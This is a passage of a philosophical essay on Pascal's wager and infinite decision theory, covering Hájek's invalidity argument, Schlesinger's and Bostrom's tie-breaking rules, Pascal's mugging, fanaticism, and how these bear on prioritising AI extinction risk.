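Hájek thinks all these repairs fail as versions of Pascal's argument. Pascal held that salvation is the best possible thing, and wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is as far above ω as ω is above 1. On the lexical version, God could have created a third kind of value that always takes priority over heavenly value, so salvation would be far from the best possible thing.

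If the utility of salvation is reflexive under both addition and multiplication, as ∞ is, deciding by coin toss ties with wagering outright and the argument is invalid. If it is reflexive under neither, the argument is valid but something could be better than salvation. Pascal needs a utility that stays the same when one adds to it but shrinks when one multiplies it by ½, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one.

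Perhaps human beings can only enjoy so much, and salvation gives them all they can enjoy. Hájek considers this reply and answers that God could have created people with a greater capacity for enjoyment.

Others are less worried. Jackson and Rogers find the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance much more plausible than the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. If the two conflict, they would give up the second, and they regard the conflict as a problem for Pascal's theology. Michael Rota suggests that salvation need only be the best thing possible for humans as they actually are. Wenmackers, whom Hájek and Jackson quote, points out that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any possible reward. That seems right, since a thermometer can be marked up to 200 degrees even if the room could never get that hot. Hájek can still say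 that these replies depart from Pascal's text, and Bartha agrees with him about that, but someone deciding whether to wager need not agree with Pascal about infinity.

Schlesinger avoids the choice between the two kinds of number by changing the decision rule. He keeps ∞ as the utility of salvation, so ∞ + 1 is still ∞. The first horn of Hájek's dilemma is that a fully reflexive utility makes Pascal's argument invalid, but this assumes that expected utility alone ranks the options. With Schlesinger's rule as an extra premise, the argument is valid.

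This escape undermines one argument that salvation is the best possible thing, though. Under Schlesinger's rule, certain salvation and a 0.0002 chance of it both have utility ∞, yet the first is far better. Since two things can have the same utility without being equally good, the fact that ∞ + 1 equals ∞ no longer shows that salvation plus some further good is no better than salvation alone. A defender of Schlesinger can still hold that salvation is the best possible thing, but only as a separate claim. Bartha's theory similarly allows salvation to be unsurpassable without proving that it is.

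### Making damnation infinitely bad

Hájek (2018), in *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, reviewed twelve valid reformulations of the wager, some of which change the decision table and some the decision rule. One keeps the utility of salvation at ∞ and sets that of damnation at −∞. It preserves the idea that nothing could be better than salvation, but on Hájek's reading Pascal did not think damnation was infinitely bad.

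With Pascal's two original acts, the change distinguishes outright wagering from the coin toss. Wagering for God outright still has an expected utility of ∞, but wagering against God now has −∞, so the coin toss has (½ × ∞) + (½ × −∞), which is undefined. Since ∞ is neither greater nor less than an undefined value, one still needs a reason to prefer outright wagering to the coin toss.

The advantage disappears if outright wagering can fail. In the example, a person who wagers outright has a 0.8 chance of ending up a believer. If God damns everyone else, the expected utility of outright wagering is

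0.01 × [(0.8 × ∞) + (0.2 × −∞)] + (0.99 × f₁),

which is also undefined. Tossing the coin and ignoring the matter are undefined too, so the calculation ranks none of them.

A defender could say that God never damns people who sincerely try to believe. If their efforts fail, they get some finite outcome, and outright wagering is worth ∞ again. But a person might also stop trying, or lose their faith before death. Duff argued that no course of action guarantees that a person will not come to believe, but none guarantees that they will remain a believer either. If damnation is worth −∞, any chance of it makes the expected utility undefined.

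Bartha's relative utilities avoid this problem by using damnation as the base point. Damnation then counts as 0, salvation as 1, and an earthly life with no afterlife as some number a between 0 and 1. Finite differences between earthly lives are too small to affect a. Since the probability that God does not exist is 0.99, outright wagering is worth 0.008 + 0.99a, the coin toss 0.0041 + 0.99a, and ignoring the matter 0.0002 + 0.99a. Outright wagering ranks first for any value of a, even though it can fail.

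The same scale also takes hell into account, which the rule fails to do. In the earlier comparison, the even chance of heaven or hell is worth 0.5. The 0.49 chance of heaven, with an earthly life otherwise, is worth 0.49 + 0.51a, which is more than 0.5 if a is above about 0.02.

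## What does the rule imply for fanaticism and for priorities in AI risk?

Normally, a tie-breaker matters only occasionally. But if every act has infinite expected utility, as Hájek argues, then every choice is a tie, and Schlesinger's rule has to settle all of them, including trivial ones such as whether to have tea or coffee.

A surgeon might think she has a 0.00800 chance of salvation if she stays at her hospital, where she will save a thousand lives, and a 0.00801 chance if she enters a convent. Both options have infinite expected utility, so by the rule she should enter the convent. The same would be true if staying saved a million lives, or any other finite number, because only the extra 0.00001 chance of salvation counts. If she believed that God rewards people who save lives, staying could offer the better chance. But her patients would then matter only as a means to her own salvation,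 and a slight change in her theology could still make the convent the better choice under the rule.

This is infinite fanaticism, the view that any increase in the probability of an infinite good outweighs any finite good. By Pascal's own arithmetic, the surgeon's two chances are equally good, so she may take either, but Schlesinger's rule requires her to take the higher one.

A gentler tie-breaker is hard to find. Comparing finite goods first would keep the surgeon at the hospital, but it would favour ignoring religion whenever a secular life is more pleasant, so it would no longer answer the mixed-strategy objection. She might instead disregard any difference in the chance of salvation smaller than 0.001. She could then trade a 0.0009 chance for a better job, another 0.0009 for a better house, and so on. After nine such trades she would have given up her whole 0.008 chance, although the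 same rule forbids giving it up all at once.

Doubting Pascal's premises doesn't help either. Even a tiny credence in them makes all of a sceptic's acts tie. Hájek calls this argument "Pascal's Revenge" and discusses it further in *Pascal's Ultimate Gamble* (2015). If the sceptic gives the premises one chance in a million, the chances of salvation in the earlier example all shrink by a factor of a million, but their order stays the same. A sceptic who accepts Schlesinger's rule should therefore wager outright. However, the rule needs an extension if infinitely bad outcomes are also possible.

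### Bostrom's extended rule

Nick Bostrom proposes one in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), which addresses a moral problem raised by cosmology. The universe may well be infinite and contain infinitely many happy and unhappy lives. If the value of a world is the sum of the value in it, the value of such a world is undefined, and no finite good deed changes it. Giving such a world any positive probability makes the expected value of every act undefined, so feeding the starving ranks no higher than genocide. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

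His Extended Decision Rule has two steps:

1. For each act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad. Subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Choose the act with the largest difference.
2. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

Bostrom presents the first step as a generalisation, or correction, of a principle from Schlesinger's 1988 book on religion. Unlike Schlesinger's rule, it takes hell into account, so an even chance of heaven or hell scores 0, below a 0.49 chance of heaven with no chance of hell. The second step lets finite goods matter when the probabilities of infinite outcomes match exactly, so the choice between tea and coffee can then depend on taste.

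Bostrom then raises what he calls the fanaticism problem. The extended rule requires an act that would make infinite good 0.00000000000001% more likely, with no offsetting effect on infinite bad, even if the act would certainly destroy a million human species. Bostrom finds this hard to endorse, and worries even more that far-fetched speculation about deities or unknown physics would come to dominate moral deliberation in ordinary life.

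These speculations are very unlikely to cancel out. For every story in which an act brings infinite good, there is another in which it brings infinite bad, but Bostrom argues that the probabilities would have to match exactly. People's credences depend on hunches, analogies and half-remembered authorities, so an exact match would be extraordinary. Without one, even a tiny difference in probability determines the choice, which seems even worse than letting a firm conviction determine it.

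A more promising defence is that the most likely infinite scenarios happen to favour decent behaviour. Bostrom imagines that our descendants might discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger probably makes it more likely that humanity survives to do this and does it well, and genocide makes it less likely. Bostrom concludes that the rule's practical advice may not be all that radical. But this defence rests on an empirical guess, and it strangely makes the wrongness of genocide depend on a slight statistical connection to infinite value, when the harm to the victims seems enough to make it wrong.

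He also considers ignoring very unlikely outcomes, but it is hard to choose a threshold. One low enough to include nuclear accidents would also include infinite worlds, since an infinite universe is more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor. Ignoring infinite worlds whatever their probability avoids that problem but distorts ordinary decisions. A research council that did so would favour physicists testing the theory that the universe is finite over a slightly stronger team testing the theory that it is infinite, because it would disregard the cases where the stronger team turned out to be right.

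### Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism doesn't require infinity. In a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2007 and Bostrom developed in 2009, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. As Hájek and Jackson retell it, the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he gives the promise a credence of one in 10 quadrillion. The expected benefit of paying is

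10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Mixed strategies don't tie with paying outright here. Paying outright has a net expected value of 99 days, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay has 49.5, and refusing has 0. Expected utility already ranks the three, so the mixed-strategy objection doesn't apply and Schlesinger's rule isn't needed. Anyone who thinks Pascal should keep his wallet has to dispute the numbers or expected utility itself.

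Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, dispute the numbers. Their "many muggers" response resembles the many-gods objection. For each mugger who rewards payment, Pascal should consider another who would reward refusal. This is the cancellation argument again, but it is much easier to defend when the stakes are finite. If Pascal's credence in the contrary mugger is more than 99 percent of his credence in the real one, the net benefit of paying is less than one day, and he should keep the wallet. If the prize were infinite, even 99.9999 percent would not be enough.

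Finite and infinite fanaticism also differ in how large the prize must be. Under finite fanaticism, for any finite good and any positive probability, there is some finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the good for certain. The prize may have to grow as the probability shrinks, so a person can still turn down a particular offer because its chance of success is too small. Bostrom notes that turning down an infinite prize for this reason would require its probability to be smaller than every positive real number.

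### Arguments about finite fanaticism

Even the finite view, which many people find absurd, is surprisingly difficult to reject, as an argument by Beckstead and Thomas shows. The argument starts with an option that saves 1,000 lives for certain. A 99 percent chance of saving ten times as many seems better. Cutting that chance by another 1 percent, in exchange for ten times as many lives again, seems better still. After 917 such steps, the chance is below 1 in 10,000, and the number of lives is absurdly large but still finite. If each option is better than the one before it, and betterness is transitive, the last option is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

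To stop the sequence, one has to hold that at some point no increase in the number of lives can make up for a 1 percent cut in the chance. According to Hájek and Jackson's summary, Beckstead and Thomas conclude that one must accept fanaticism, be extraordinarily averse to risk, or give up transitivity.

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism because, he argues, denying it has worse consequences. He begins with a choice between saving one life for certain and creating a tiny probability of infinitely many future lives. Someone could avoid fanaticism, for example, by putting an upper limit on how valuable a world can be, with each extra happy life adding less as the total approaches the limit. But the value of saving people today would then depend on how many happy people have already lived, including any in galaxies nobody will ever visit, and it seems odd that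 a charity should need to know that.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I'm a fanatic* also uses transitivity and dominance to defend fanaticism, and argues that intuition is weak evidence against such basic principles.

Fanatics also have trouble with some of the same principles. Someone who maximises expected utility, with no upper limit on utility, should value the St Petersburg game above every prize it can pay. Whatever they win, they would rather give it back and play again, and they know this before the first toss. According to Hájek and Jackson, Russell concludes that the situation is "unstable" because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it.

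A popular compromise is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith defends a version in which every gamble has some probability threshold below which a rational person may ignore outcomes. One problem is that the probability of each outcome depends on how finely outcomes are described. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood can be split into 10,000 more specific floods, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, and a person who ignored each of those would ignore the flood. Kosonen also objects that people who discount small probabilities can be led through a series of bets that guarantees them a loss.

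Some philosophers would ignore only far-fetched possibilities, whatever their probability. Kaczmarek imagines a warlord who, in exchange for a wallet, will release a medicine that could save millions of people, but only if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but paying the warlord seems more reasonable than paying the mugger because snow is at least the sort of thing that happens. Nobody has yet drawn the line between unlikely and far-fetched possibilities without creating new paradoxes.

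### Leben's wager about AI

People have used Pascal's reasoning against dangerous technology for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal from the 1970s to ban recombinant DNA research if there was "even the smallest possibility" that it would create a killer bacterium against which humans are helpless. Derek Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) sets out a similar argument about AI. According to this argument, the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, AI has a plausible chance of causing it, and a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, so the risks of AI outweigh its benefits.

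Hájek and Jackson cite Leben for that conclusion, but Leben goes on to reverse it. Leben thinks it is also plausible that humanity might go extinct because it lacked superintelligent AI to protect it from some other threat, and says that the two infinite losses cancel out. That leaves finite benefits such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour creating AI.

The arithmetic doesn't support the last step. If a policy has a probability p of an infinite loss, and its other outcomes have a finite value f, its expected utility is

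(p × −∞) + ((1 − p) × f) = −∞.

Creating AI, not creating it, and tossing a coin to decide therefore all tie at −∞. The coin toss is the mixed-strategy objection in reverse. Finite benefits can't break the tie, however large f is, so Leben needs an extra rule. Under his rule, the probability of each catastrophe doesn't matter once both are plausible, so a 50 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance would count as equally bad.

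The counterpart of Schlesinger's rule is to choose the policy with the smallest chance of infinite loss. Here are some invented numbers:

| Policy | Chance of infinite loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI quickly | 0.05 | −∞ |
| Build it slowly | 0.02 | −∞ |
| Never build it | 0.03 | −∞ |

By this rule, humanity should build AI slowly. If the chance under a policy of never building it were 0.01, humanity should never build it. This seems a better approach than Leben's because the answer depends on which policy is safest. But the rule is just as fanatical as the original, since it implies that delaying a cure for every disease by a century would be right if that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.00001.

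Extinction also may not be an infinite loss, and Leben says only that "perhaps" it is. If humanity would otherwise have a long but finite future, the loss from extinction is finite. Dying out itself can't be the infinite loss either, because if humanity must die out eventually, every policy leads to that loss with probability 1, and the rule can't choose between them.

### AI risk with finite stakes

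Bostrom's best-known advice about existential risk resembles Schlesinger's rule applied to finite outcomes. In 2002 he suggested maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered this as a rule of thumb, so it allows exceptions when following it would sacrifice too much. But like Schlesinger's rule, it ignores how good the successful outcomes are, so it would rank a 0.90 chance of a mediocre future above a 0.89 chance of one twice as good.

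The usual case for working on AI risk needs neither rule, because it rests on the claim that AI has a more than tiny chance of killing a very large but finite number of people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, before counting any future generations. Such estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, and they could be far too high or too low. But guarding against a risk of this size is not fanatical, since people reasonably buy fire insurance against much smaller ones.

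Critics can accept all of this and reply that what matters to a donor is how much one grant changes the risk, which may be very little. No donor faces a choice between a 5 percent risk and none. Suppose $10 billion of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. A grant of $100,000 then lowers it by 1 in 10 million. That saves 800 lives in expectation, but the grant will almost certainly make no difference. If the same money would save 20 people for certain elsewhere, preferring the grant begins to look like the reasoning that led Pascal to hand his wallet to the mugger.

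The comparison with the mugger isn't quite fair, though, because small reductions in risk add up across donors, while handing over more wallets achieves nothing similar. If 100,000 donors each face this choice and each ignores the 1 in 10 million chance, they save 2 million people for certain but give up work worth 80 million lives in expectation. Together, they could have reduced the risk by one percentage point, which is not negligible.

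However, this defence assumes that the safety work as a whole is effective. If it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving the reduction at all, the grant is worth 0.8 lives in expectation, and the 20 certain lives are the better choice even for a fanatic. A donor could restore the case for the grant by counting the trillions of people who might live if humanity survives. With enough future people, even a 10⁻³⁰ increase in the chance of a good future could outweigh the 20 lives, but an argument that relies on chances that small does need finite fanaticism. *Why I'm a fanatic* recommends AI safety on fanatical grounds, but says that people who reject fanaticism should prioritise the far future too. Whether people who reject fanaticism should do so depends largely on how much difference the work makes.
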